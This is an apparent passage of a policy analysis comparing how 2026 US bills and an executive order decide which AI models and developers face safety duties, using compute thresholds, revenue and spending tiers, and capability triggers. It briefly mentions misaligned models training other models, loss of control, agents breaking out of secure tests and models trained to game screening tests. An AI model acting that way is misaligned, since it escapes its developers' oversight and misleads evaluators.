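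Developers may find the total hard to establish too. Hooker points out that companies often publish a model between stages of training and others continue training it, so no single company has a record of every operation. When many participants train a model together on their own machines, the total may be impossible to trace, and a cloud company's records help little because the chips have many owners.

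### Compute as the only test and as a first filter

There is fairly strong evidence against using 10^26 as the only test of which models are dangerous. DeepSeek-V3 came close to the leading models with a thirtieth of the threshold compute, and GPT-5 probably improved on GPT-4.5 with less compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argued that compute is too imperfect a measure to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how such a measure can go wrong, now that reinforcement learning and inference matter more. It does not reject thresholds, but argues that any thresholds lawmakers adopt should be open to change.

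Compute has held up better as a first filter. No other measure in Heim and Koessler's comparison is as easy to check before training begins, and later research has not produced one that is. A very large training run is still a good reason to look at a model, because the model may have abilities that nobody has seen before. The efficiency estimates don't contradict this, but they show that other models deserve attention too.

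Later tests can correct only one of the two kinds of error a filter makes. If a law covers a harmless weather model, tests can show that it is harmless and the regulator can release the developer from further duties, provided the law allows this. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody has to test it, so the mistake may go unnoticed until someone uses the model to cause harm. This is a reason to set a first filter low and attach only light duties to it.

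S. 2938 sets a high threshold and imposes heavy duties on developers above it. Heim and Koessler's approach would instead fit a lower threshold that at first required only a short notification.

How low the threshold should be depends on how many models a regulator can handle. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 77 models would be above 10^25 operations by the end of 2026, compared with 24 above 10^26. A government office can handle 77 short notifications, but it might not be able to test 77 models thoroughly. A threshold of 10^25 would still miss DeepSeek-V3. Lowering it to 3 × 10^24 would include that model, along with many others of similar size whose developers have far less money than OpenAI.

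Any general threshold low enough to cover xTrimoPGLM, which took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train, would also cover many ordinary language models. To cover specialised models like this one, Congress would need a separate threshold or a trigger based on what the model can do.

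## June and July 2026: thresholds on the size of the developer

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding thresholds for the developer's size. On 4 June 2026 they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which sorted developers by revenue. Seven weeks later they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which sorts them by revenue and AI spending together.

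Legislators can use a threshold on developer size to identify the companies most likely to build something dangerous and to exempt companies too small to afford compliance, but the same number rarely works well for both.

### Why regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for the first purpose. Some of the dangers they describe have little to do with any model's features. A developer might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. The developer might also hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such things. Duties that concern only a model's properties would not address these failures.

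Other dangers come from combining models. A developer might have a highly capable model that can act on its own but lacks information from unpublished research on biological threats, and a much weaker model that has this information. Neither is very dangerous alone, but the capable model could get the information from the weaker one. A company can also divide a hard task among hundreds of small models working in parallel, each trained with far less than 10^26 operations. A threshold applied to each model separately misses both cases.

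Faults can also spread inside a company if a developer uses a misaligned model (one that pursues goals the developer did not intend) to train new models or watch for intruders.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than like drugs, since developers keep running and changing their systems after release. Regulators approve each drug separately because a pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier through anything the manufacturer does afterwards. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its processes fail, so many financial rules apply to the institution and depend on its size. The comparison with banking fits a chatbot on the developer's own servers better than a model whose parameters anyone can download.

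There are also practical arguments for a company-based trigger. It should need fewer revisions, because the leading companies change less quickly than their models, and legislators without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. It also avoids disputes about which operations count toward a compute threshold. If states counted them differently, a model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

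Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on "covered artificial intelligence research and development". The term means work on models trained on large, diverse datasets with the stated or foreseeable aim of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks. A company that spent $3 billion on weather forecasting would not be covered. A new laboratory with a budget of $1.5 billion would be covered from its first day, though a regulator would need to see the budget to establish this. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the clause as an illustration, and would also consider counting only spending on compute, or combining two measures with "and" or "or".

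### What a size threshold misses

A small company can have a dangerous model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why regulators could concentrate on a few large developers. When capability came mainly from scale, progress required huge amounts of chips and energy, and regulators could see who was buying them. If capability comes increasingly from better methods, that advantage weakens.

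At the H100 price used for SB 1047, DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 training operations would cost about $4.6 million. Salaries, failed experiments and data would add a great deal to that, but a company could spend ten times as much to develop such a model and still spend less than a twentieth of Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold.

They do not claim that their approach should be the only one. They think the main task for now is to learn what the newest systems can do, and that large developers will usually reach new abilities first. That is a good reason to start with large developers, but a weaker reason to leave out smaller companies that catch up later. The argument for a training-cost floor has the same weakness.

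Spending is also an imprecise measure of danger. A company that spends $300 million on a failed project moves closer to the threshold, while a more efficient rival could build a better model and stay below it. A group might also divide its AI work among several companies to keep each one under the limit, so a size test has to specify which related companies count together.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, compares state and international rules and finds that governments broadly agree on the duties of developers but differ on what to govern.

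The 2026 proposals only partly follow Ball and Ramakrishnan. Both House texts apply only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer's size then determines whether it has duties and how many. Because this size test can only exempt companies or reduce their duties, it does not extend coverage to DeepSeek-V3 or any other capable model below the compute threshold.

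### From California's $500 million to the June draft

The size test in the June draft came largely from the states. California's SB 53 places its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York and Illinois used the same figure. New York's RAISE Act had earlier based its size test on total spending on compute for frontier models. By August 2026, according to ARI, three states had enacted laws requiring frontier safety frameworks.

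In all three states, any company that trains a model above the 10^26 threshold is a "frontier developer" with some duties, and one that also has revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" with more. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) finds that the federal draft largely matches the state definitions of a large developer and a frontier model. The draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, but because of this overlap, most companies losing state duties would have gained similar federal ones.

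The federal drafters made one important change by adding a revenue floor to the lower tier. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, gives the two tests:

- A **frontier developer** has trained a frontier model, or started to, and had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.
- A **large frontier developer** meets the same training test and had more than $500 million in gross revenue in that year.

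Both include the revenue of affiliated companies. All frontier developers would have had to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious safety incidents, but only large ones would have had to publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors.

Revenue has advantages as a test because companies already calculate it, auditors check it, and it roughly indicates how many customers a company serves. But "gross revenue" includes everything a company sells. A bank that took in $20 billion a year and trained a single frontier model for its own staff would have been a large frontier developer, even if it spent only $150 million on AI.

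Using the previous calendar year also delays coverage. Suppose a company with no revenue in 2026 launches a popular model in February 2027 and earns $3 billion by December. Under the draft, it would have no duties as a developer until January 2028, when its model might already have been in use for eleven months.

### A rich laboratory with nothing to sell

The revenue floor also excludes well-funded companies that have no product. The Canary Institute's post *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory led by Ilya Sutskever that has raised more than $3 billion and has no revenue. According to the post, the laboratory could easily have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and "wouldn't have to tell a soul", though the post does not claim that it has done so. At the H100 price, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $139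 million, less than 5 per cent of the laboratory's funding.

A laboratory without customers can still pose some of the risks the draft was meant to address. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident included the theft of a model's parameters and loss of control over the model, either of which can happen before the first sale. Defending the floor on the ground that such a laboratory has exposed nobody to its model leaves out these risks.

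The floor did little for ordinary small businesses, because the 10^26 compute threshold in the June draft already left most of them out. A company that can spend around $100 million on one training run is rarely a small business. For now, a further exemption for low revenue would mostly benefit companies funded by investors rather than sales. HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025 that regulated uses of AI, instead exempted companies that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small businesses.

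This would change if training became much cheaper. If a university could train a model with 10^26 operations for $14 million, a $50 million revenue floor might spare it some paperwork, provided that "revenue" in the draft excludes tuition fees and research grants. A large university would exceed the floor if those counted as revenue.

The Canary Institute also observes in its post that almost every developer at that level either was large or had almost no revenue. If so, very few companies had revenue between $50 million and $500 million, and the lower tier would have applied to almost none.

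ArentFox Schiff thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee and was best seen as a way to start discussion. Seven weeks later, the draft's sponsors proposed new thresholds.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the bill on 23 July. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, says the requirements are tiered by the developer's size. The clauses below come from the text Trahan's office posted in July.

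The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A foundation model must have broad training data, be designed for general output and be adaptable to many tasks. The bill would therefore not cover a model that only forecasts weather, however much compute its training used.

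In the file that Trahan's office posted, text copied from the typeset pages reads "10✖26", while a plain version further down has "10^26". Read as a multiplication, the first would mean 260 operations and would cover practically every foundation model ever made. The sign is probably an error in converting the file. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office prints the figure as 10²⁶, so the sponsors clearly meant the exponent, but any such law would need to print it correctly when enacted.

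The bill sorts developers of frontier models into three tiers. Both amounts are totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Gross revenue | AI spending | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, have a yearly audit, and register |
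| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. In all three tiers, the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The base tier closes much of the gap in the June draft, because a laboratory with no revenue becomes a frontier developer once it has trained a frontier model. It probably becomes one earlier, since the definition includes an entity that has "initiated the training", but the timing is as unclear as it is under the similar phrase in S. 2938.

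The base tier does not require testing. The report on a new model must list each assessment of catastrophic risk carried out under the developer's safety framework, but only large developers must have a framework, so a developer in the base tier could truthfully list none. The duty to assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities starts at the large tier, so the thresholds of $50 million and $1 billion matter at least as much as 10^26 in deciding who must test.

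A laboratory that keeps its model to itself has even fewer duties. It must publish a report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to others. Until then, its main duty in the base tier is to report incidents. It doesn't have to register, so the Commerce Department might not know that it exists. The laboratory might argue that the bill doesn't cover it, because a foundation model must be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". That argument looks weak, since the bill refers to internal use many times, but adding internal use to the definition could settle the question.

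### What the 36-month totals measure

The $50 million in the July bill looks like the $50 million in the June draft, but it is much easier to reach. The June figure was for one year and the July figure is for three, so a company reaches it with average revenue of about $17 million a year. For the other amounts, the annual averages are:

- $333 million in AI spending for the large tier
- $1.67 billion in revenue for the very large tier
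- $3.33 billion in AI spending for the very large tier.

A company that spends $333 million a year on AI will usually have revenue of at least $17 million, so the revenue condition mainly keeps laboratories with few or no sales out of the large tier. The June draft left out this kind of company entirely.

Under the bill, a company's tier depends on its totals on the first day of each month. A fast-growing company can therefore enter a tier during the year, instead of waiting until January as it would have under the June draft. It can also leave a tier when a year of heavy spending falls outside the 36-month window. Its status as a frontier developer does not expire in this way, because the test is whether a company "has trained" a frontier model.

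AI spending covers development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, for any kind of AI. A carmaker that had trained one frontier model would have to count its work on self-driving software too. The bill is broader here than Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause, which counts only work on general-purpose models. Because security counts, a developer spending just under $1 billion could enter the large tier by protecting its models better. Excluding security would avoid this but would lead to disputes over which engineers count as security staff.

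The definition also counts spending "without regard to" whether the company treats it as an expense or an asset, so a developer cannot delay coverage through its choice of accounting method. Suppose a company pays $900 million for a cluster of chips and spreads the cost evenly over six years. Only $450 million would appear as an expense over three years, but the bill counts the whole $900 million.

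The bill has no method for dividing the cost of chips used both to train models and to run them for customers. Running a model for customers is not on the list of activities, so if the cluster spends half its time on each, the company could reasonably count only $450 million. Lori Trahan's office describes the bill's rulemaking power as narrow, and none of the listed rules concerns how to calculate spending.

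The definition of an affiliate has a flaw that could matter more. Each of its three tests refers to control through an "intermediary" (a company in between), whereas American securities rules usually cover both direct and indirect control. Read literally, the bill would leave out a parent company that owns an AI laboratory directly, so the parent's revenue and spending would not count towards the laboratory's total. A court might reject that reading because the purpose of counting affiliates is plain, but adding "directly or" would remove the doubt.

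Even a corrected definition of "affiliate" would not cover every company that supports a developer. It would exclude a cloud company that holds 30 per cent of a developer's shares but does not control it. Leaving out that company's revenue is probably right, since otherwise a start-up could enter the highest tier by accepting money from a large investor.

### A threshold that can only go up

Section 3(f) lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

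The criteria for using the power can support either raising or lowering a threshold. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level best suited to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not. The Under Secretary must also consider efficiency, costs, inflation and the effect on regulated companies. The table shows whether some of these factors favor a higher or lower threshold.

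| Factor | Compute threshold | Spending thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms need fewer operations for the same ability | Lower | Lower |
| Better chips make each operation cheaper | Unchanged, or higher to spare small developers | Lower |
| General prices rise | Unchanged | Higher |
| Compliance turns out to burden harmless companies | Higher | Higher |

The first row is the main problem. An Under Secretary who found that models trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations had a dangerous ability would have good reason to lower the threshold to that level, but the closest number the bill allows is 10^26.

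At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the decision and the reasons for it. The bill does not require the Under Secretary to consider whether the threshold is too high or to send Congress a proposal, though an official who thought it was too high could say so in the published reasons, and Congress could act on them. The June draft came closer to such a requirement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the head of the government's AI standards centre would have recommended each year, starting by January 2028, whether key definitions needed updating. The July bill drops those recommendations.

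It is also unclear whether the Under Secretary could undo an increase. Suppose the Under Secretary raises the compute threshold to 10^27, and tests a year later show that models at 5 × 10^26 can help build a weapon. Agencies can normally repeal their own regulations, and repealing this one would restore the number in the statute. But a developer could argue that Congress gave only the power to increase the threshold. The instruction to set each threshold at the best level supports the Under Secretary, but a dispute could last longer than the training run that caused it. Any new regulation would also have to wait at least 180 days after publication to take effect.

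The clause also has a drafting error. It refers to thresholds in subsections (l), (o) and (v) of section 2, but the definitions there are numbered. The letters match the numbers by their position in the alphabet, so (l), the twelfth letter, refers to definition 12, the frontier model. Someone evidently changed the list from letters to numbers without updating the references. The meaning is clear enough, and the committee could easily correct the error.

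There is a serious case for letting an official raise the threshold but not lower it. Lowering it would expose new companies to penalties of up to $1 million a day and to orders that can stop their work, so it is reasonable for elected members of Congress to keep that decision for themselves. Investors in a company below the threshold would also know that only Congress could lower it to cover that company.

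The growing number of large models is another reason for the same choice. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the number of models above 10^26 operations will rise from 24 at the end of 2026 to 81 at the end of 2028. If many of them turn out to be harmless, the Commerce Department will need to narrow the bill's coverage quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that covering too many companies would draw the government's few technical experts away from the most worrying systems.

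A one-way power can still be misused. An administration opposed to regulation could try to raise the threshold to 10^30, so that the law covered practically no systems. It would first have to take public comments, and it would have to defend the number in court against the bill's criteria. That defense would be hard, but the case might take years. S. 2938 avoids this by requiring Congress to approve a change in either direction.

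The bill also bars states from imposing new duties on safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The ban protects anyone who builds or trains an AI model, regardless of size. According to Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold, a company between the old and new thresholds would lose its federal duties, and states could not replace them.

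The argument for letting an official raise thresholds but not lower them is stronger for dollar thresholds than for compute thresholds. Inflation gradually makes a fixed dollar threshold stricter, and an official can correct this without reconsidering the whole law. A fixed compute threshold is expected to become too lenient instead, at least relative to what models can do. Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold as far as 10^25, with advance notice to the committees. The size tests would keep most small developers out of the upper tiers, so a lower compute threshold would usually require them only to publish a report and disclose incidents.

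### Anthropic's "or"

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, has proposed its own size threshold for a federal law, which would cover developers with $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on AI research.

The first difference from the House texts is that only revenue from AI counts. A bank that earns $20 billion from loans and trains one model for its staff would not be covered unless its AI research cost $1 billion a year. This is fairer to companies for which AI is a sideline, but it requires a rule for what counts as AI revenue. A software company that adds a chatbot to its word processor and raises the price by 10 per cent might count only the revenue from the increase, or all revenue from subscriptions that include the chatbot.

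The second difference is that Anthropic's test covers a developer if either its revenue or its spending is high enough, while the FRONTIER Act's large tier requires both. A developer can therefore stay out of the Act's large tier by keeping either one down, for example by delaying sales. Under Anthropic's test, a developer that delayed sales would still be covered if its spending were high enough.

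Anthropic is large enough that it would face the duties under any of these tests, so it has a commercial interest in well-funded rivals facing them too. That is a reason to look closely at the numbers, though a test can be sensible even if it benefits the company that proposed it.

### Three companies under three tests

Three hypothetical companies show how much these choices matter. Each has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, has no affiliates, earns all its revenue from AI, and spends all its money on AI research.

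- **Alder** is a research laboratory with no revenue. It spends $2 billion a year.
- **Birch** sells a specialised assistant to law firms. It earns $100 million a year and spends $500 million.
- **Cedar** runs a popular chatbot. It earns $3 billion a year and spends $5 billion.

The FRONTIER Act uses 36-month totals. If these figures have been the same for three years, as assumed in the table, Alder's totals are zero and $6 billion, Birch's are $300 million and $1.5 billion, and Cedar's are $9 billion and $15 billion.

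| Company | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | No duties | Frontier developer | Covered |
| Birch | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Not covered |
| Cedar | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer | Covered |

All three tests would cover Cedar, but they differ on Alder and Birch. The FRONTIER Act would require a safety framework and an audit from Birch but not from Alder, which spends four times as much. Anthropic's test would cover Alder but not Birch.

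Which order is better depends on the purpose of the law. Birch already has customers, and a fault in its model could affect them immediately. Alder has four times the budget, so it is more likely to train a model with new abilities and can more easily afford an audit. Anthropic's test, which covers Alder but not Birch, is the better one for discovering new dangers early, but leaving out Birch is harder to defend if the aim is to protect the public from models already on sale.

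The results also depend on how long the companies have been operating. If all three had started a year ago, Birch would have spent $500 million and would still be in the FRONTIER Act's base tier. Cedar would be in the large tier, with $3 billion of revenue and $5 billion of spending. Both would move up at the end of their second year, when Birch's spending reached exactly $1 billion and Cedar's reached $10 billion. Anthropic's annual test would cover Alder and Cedar after one year.

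Alder would become a large frontier developer soon after it started selling. Suppose it launches a product on 1 January, after the bill's first year in force, and earns $30 million a month. By 1 March it has earned $60 million and qualifies. It then has 90 days to publish a framework and arrange an audit, so its customers might use the model for five months before Alder had to assess it. Alder is rich enough to prepare in advance, but the bill would not require it to.

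The next table changes only the word that joins the two conditions.

| Company | FRONTIER Act with "and" (as written) | FRONTIER Act with "or" | Anthropic's test with "or" (as written) | Anthropic's test with "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Frontier developer | Large | Covered | Not covered |
| Birch | Large | Large | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cedar | Very large | Very large | Covered | Covered |

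In both cases the word changes the result only for Alder, the company whose revenue and spending are furthest apart. With "or", the FRONTIER Act would require Alder to publish a safety framework and assess its models before selling anything.

If Congress replaced "and" with "or", it would also have to change the numbers. Otherwise the bank would become a very large frontier developer, because its $60 billion of revenue over three years is far above $5 billion. A start-up that had trained a frontier model would enter the large tier once it had earned $50 million, even if it had spent only $100 million, a tenth of the spending threshold. Anthropic's version, which uses "or", avoids most of these problems by counting only AI revenue and setting the amount much higher. The sponsors could do the same, or they could drop the revenue condition from the large tier and rely on the $1 billion of spending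 alone, which would include Alder but not the bank.

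## June to October 2026: proposals to define coverage by what a model can do

The House texts select a group by training compute, then narrow it by the developer's size. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instead selects models by what they can do. Two Senate plans would do the same: a draft that senators were negotiating in September, and a framework that Senator Maria Cantwell released on 7 October.

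### How the June order selects a model

The administration's work on AI safety sped up after Anthropic warned in April that its Mythos model was good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The order set up a voluntary programme in which developers show the government their most advanced models before release. It applies to any "covered frontier model". The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) does not define that term, but sets out how officials will:

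- Several agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
- They determine the threshold at which a model should count as a covered frontier model.
- The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", companies that get it early to strengthen their defences. The order rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal affairs site, points out that the president could not have required licences without an existing law or a new one from Congress.

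"Such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model meets it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that no outside expert could catch the NSA's errors.

The selection depends only on cyber skills. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although Biden's 2023 order had also listed biological weapons and deception. Because there is no compute threshold, a model trained with far less than 10^26 operations could qualify if it was good enough at hacking.

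The administration finished the programme's detailed framework in early August. The White House does not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models among the things outsiders did not know.

The most detailed public account of the framework's scope is *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report based on people familiar with the matter. They said the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity and hacking capabilities, as measured by benchmarks, and excludes open-weight models. They expected Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to have to take part, and thought SpaceX and Meta might not. They also warned that developers and the White House could disagree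 about what "state-of-the-art" means.

Another problem with "state-of-the-art" is that its meaning changes as models improve. If the best model finds 62 per cent of the flaws in a test and another finds 60 per cent, both are plausibly state of the art. If the best model a year later finds 90 per cent, a new model that finds 60 per cent would not be, even though it could do as much damage as the earlier one to anyone who has not improved their defences.

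The secrecy also affects some companies more than others. Large developers have read the framework and open-source developers largely have not, according to Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, advises developers to start evaluating whether their models might meet the threshold, but a developer that has seen neither the threshold nor the tests can only guess. Another law firm, Steptoe, guesses in *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* that the term includes highly capable general-purpose systems with advanced cyber skills and excludes routine business software.

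A column in Semafor, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, defends the secrecy. It argues that nobody yet has a settled test of AI safety to disclose, and that the programme mainly gives the government early knowledge of hacking abilities, knowledge it would want to keep private anyway. Publishing the test questions would also let developers train their models on the answers. These are good reasons to hide the tests, but weaker reasons to hide which abilities count towards coverage and roughly how much of each is needed. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simpler compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

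### The two Senate plans

The September draft, negotiated by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on the talks when no text was public. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. Thune and Klobuchar had sponsored S. 3312, which covered systems by use, so covering them by capability would be a marked change of approach.

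"Most advanced" raises the same difficulty as "state-of-the-art", and it does not specify which abilities to compare. Cruz wrote that he was working with the other two on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the final text defined coverage by those risks alone, it could miss a model that is exceptionally good at hacking, which is the only kind the June order selects.

The draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. The senators were also debating whether the Commerce Secretary could ask for proof of reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

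The framework from Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, sets out six principles for laws and executive action, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, would write standards for AI systems capable of causing catastrophic harm. The standards would address cyberattacks carried out with AI, chemical and biological dangers, systems that people can no longer control, and agents that break out of secure tests. Independent auditors would check "covered models" before release.

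According to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026), systems would get closer review if they "exhibit" dangerous capabilities or can improve themselves in ways that may bypass safety controls. A model exhibits a capability only when someone observes it, so a developer that tested very little could avoid closer review even if its model had dangerous capabilities.

Another part of the framework is based on how AI is used, and calls for human oversight in employment, health care and credit. The law firm Crowell & Moring tells health insurers that the audit requirement could lead them to examine the software they use to approve treatment, including products they buy from others. Such software can wrongly deny someone care, but it seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A bill would have to define "covered model" to settle whether the audits apply to this software.

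These definitions may soon matter more. Democrats won a Senate majority in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Cantwell could return as the committee's chair.

### Testing a model to learn whether to test it

A duty to test that depends on what a model can do is circular. Under Cantwell's wording, for example, a company that had never examined its model could not tell whether the model was capable of causing catastrophic harm, and so whether it had to be tested.

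A developer might prefer not to know whether its model is capable enough for the law to apply. Suppose a full evaluation costs $2 million and a bad result would delay release by three months. A developer that skips the evaluation saves the money and, with no result on file, can say it had no reason to think the law applied.

This objection does not rule out using test results for other purposes. The Center for AI Policy's tiers, for example, would use them to decide who needs a permit. The Senate draft's duty to design products carefully is also less circular, because a careful developer would test its model to learn what to guard against.

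A drafter has several ways to avoid requiring a full evaluation just to learn whether a model is covered. One is to require a cheap screening test of every model and a full evaluation only of those that score above a set level. Suppose developers release 1,000 harmless models and 10 dangerous ones in a year, and a $5,000 screen catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Developers would then have to fully evaluate 59 models. If each full evaluation costs $500,000, the total cost, including screening, is about $35 million, compared with $505 million for fully evaluating every model. But the screen would miss one dangerous model. The law would also need to limit which models must be screened, since otherwise developers would have to test every spam filter. Developers could also train their models to do well or badly on a published screen.

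Compute can provide that limit, but a compute threshold alone would miss capable models below it. A law could reduce that gap by requiring a full evaluation of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any smaller model that scored high on the screening test. Someone would still have to decide which smaller models to screen.

Coverage could also depend on how a new model compares with those that testers have already examined. Suppose testers found a dangerous hacking ability in a model that scored 2.5 on the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The law could then require a full evaluation of every later model that scored at least 2.4, a level that GPT-5 reaches and GPT-4.5 does not. Because this threshold is fixed, a model that reaches it would stay covered even after better models appeared, whereas a "state-of-the-art" test would stop covering it. However,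 a general score is a poor measure of specialised skills. A model trained on biology could score well below 2.4 overall and still be better than GPT-5 at designing toxins, so each danger would need its own comparison.

Congress could also require developers to declare dangerous capabilities. Developers know the most about their models, and the June order already lets them ask the government for a decision. But if they had to report only what they knew, they could avoid reporting by not testing. Requiring them to report what they "should have known" would prevent this, but would lead to arguments in court about which tests a careful company would have run. A law could reduce those arguments by requiring larger developers to file an answer of "yes", "no" or "cannot rule out" for each new model and keep the evidence, and by making failure to file a violation in itself.

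The last option is for an agency to designate models. An official can act on a leaked test result, a customer's report or an intelligence warning, none of which fits easily into a formula. The events of June 2026 show the disadvantages. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models could go ahead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary programme had become a licensing regime in practice, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion.

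Discretion can also lead to favouritism. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports. His concern applies at least as much to choosing which models to review. The White House and leading developers later reached a voluntary agreement, but the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* says companies still lack clarity on when the government may intervene and on what grounds.

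The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors and leaving the final decision to the agencies. These centres do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. A designation law could also require written reasons and allow appeals. The Senate draft would let a company go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model.

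An agency still needs access to a model before it can sensibly designate that model. ARI would have the government examine each covered developer "from the outset", testing its models and inspecting its safety practices. This avoids the circularity because the law selects the developer before the agency needs access. But the law would still have to select developers by size or compute.

### What two companies' own thresholds show

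Some developers already use capability thresholds to decide which precautions a model needs. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said the model had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers.

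The wording of a trigger can greatly affect when a law applies. A law covering models that "have" a critical capability might not have applied to Astra until 1 September, leaving two days to meet any duties before its release on 3 September. A law covering models for which the developer "cannot rule out" the capability would have applied 25 days earlier. That would still have been three days too late for a full 30-day government review before release, which would have had to begin on 4 August. A developer may know more than it announces, so an earlier private notice would probably have been possible.

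In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic judged that the model had reached one threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not a higher one. A law that used one of these thresholds would cover the model only if it adopted the lower one. A developer cannot tell from the phrase "capable of causing catastrophic harm" which of the two Congress means.

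Both companies applied their thresholds, so capability triggers can work, at least for developers with large testing teams. It is less clear whether a company with 30 employees could do the same. The two companies also wrote the thresholds, ran or commissioned the tests, and decided what the results meant. If a borderline result could bring a federal audit and months of delay, a company would have a much stronger reason to judge that its model was below the threshold.

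Developers also have some incentives to disclose dangerous capabilities. Announcing one tells customers and investors that the model is powerful, and concealing one risks the company's reputation if an attacker uses the capability. OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements are evidence that companies will sometimes declare a dangerous capability when they set the consequences themselves, but they are weak evidence about what companies would do if the government set the consequences.

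### How much weight a test can bear

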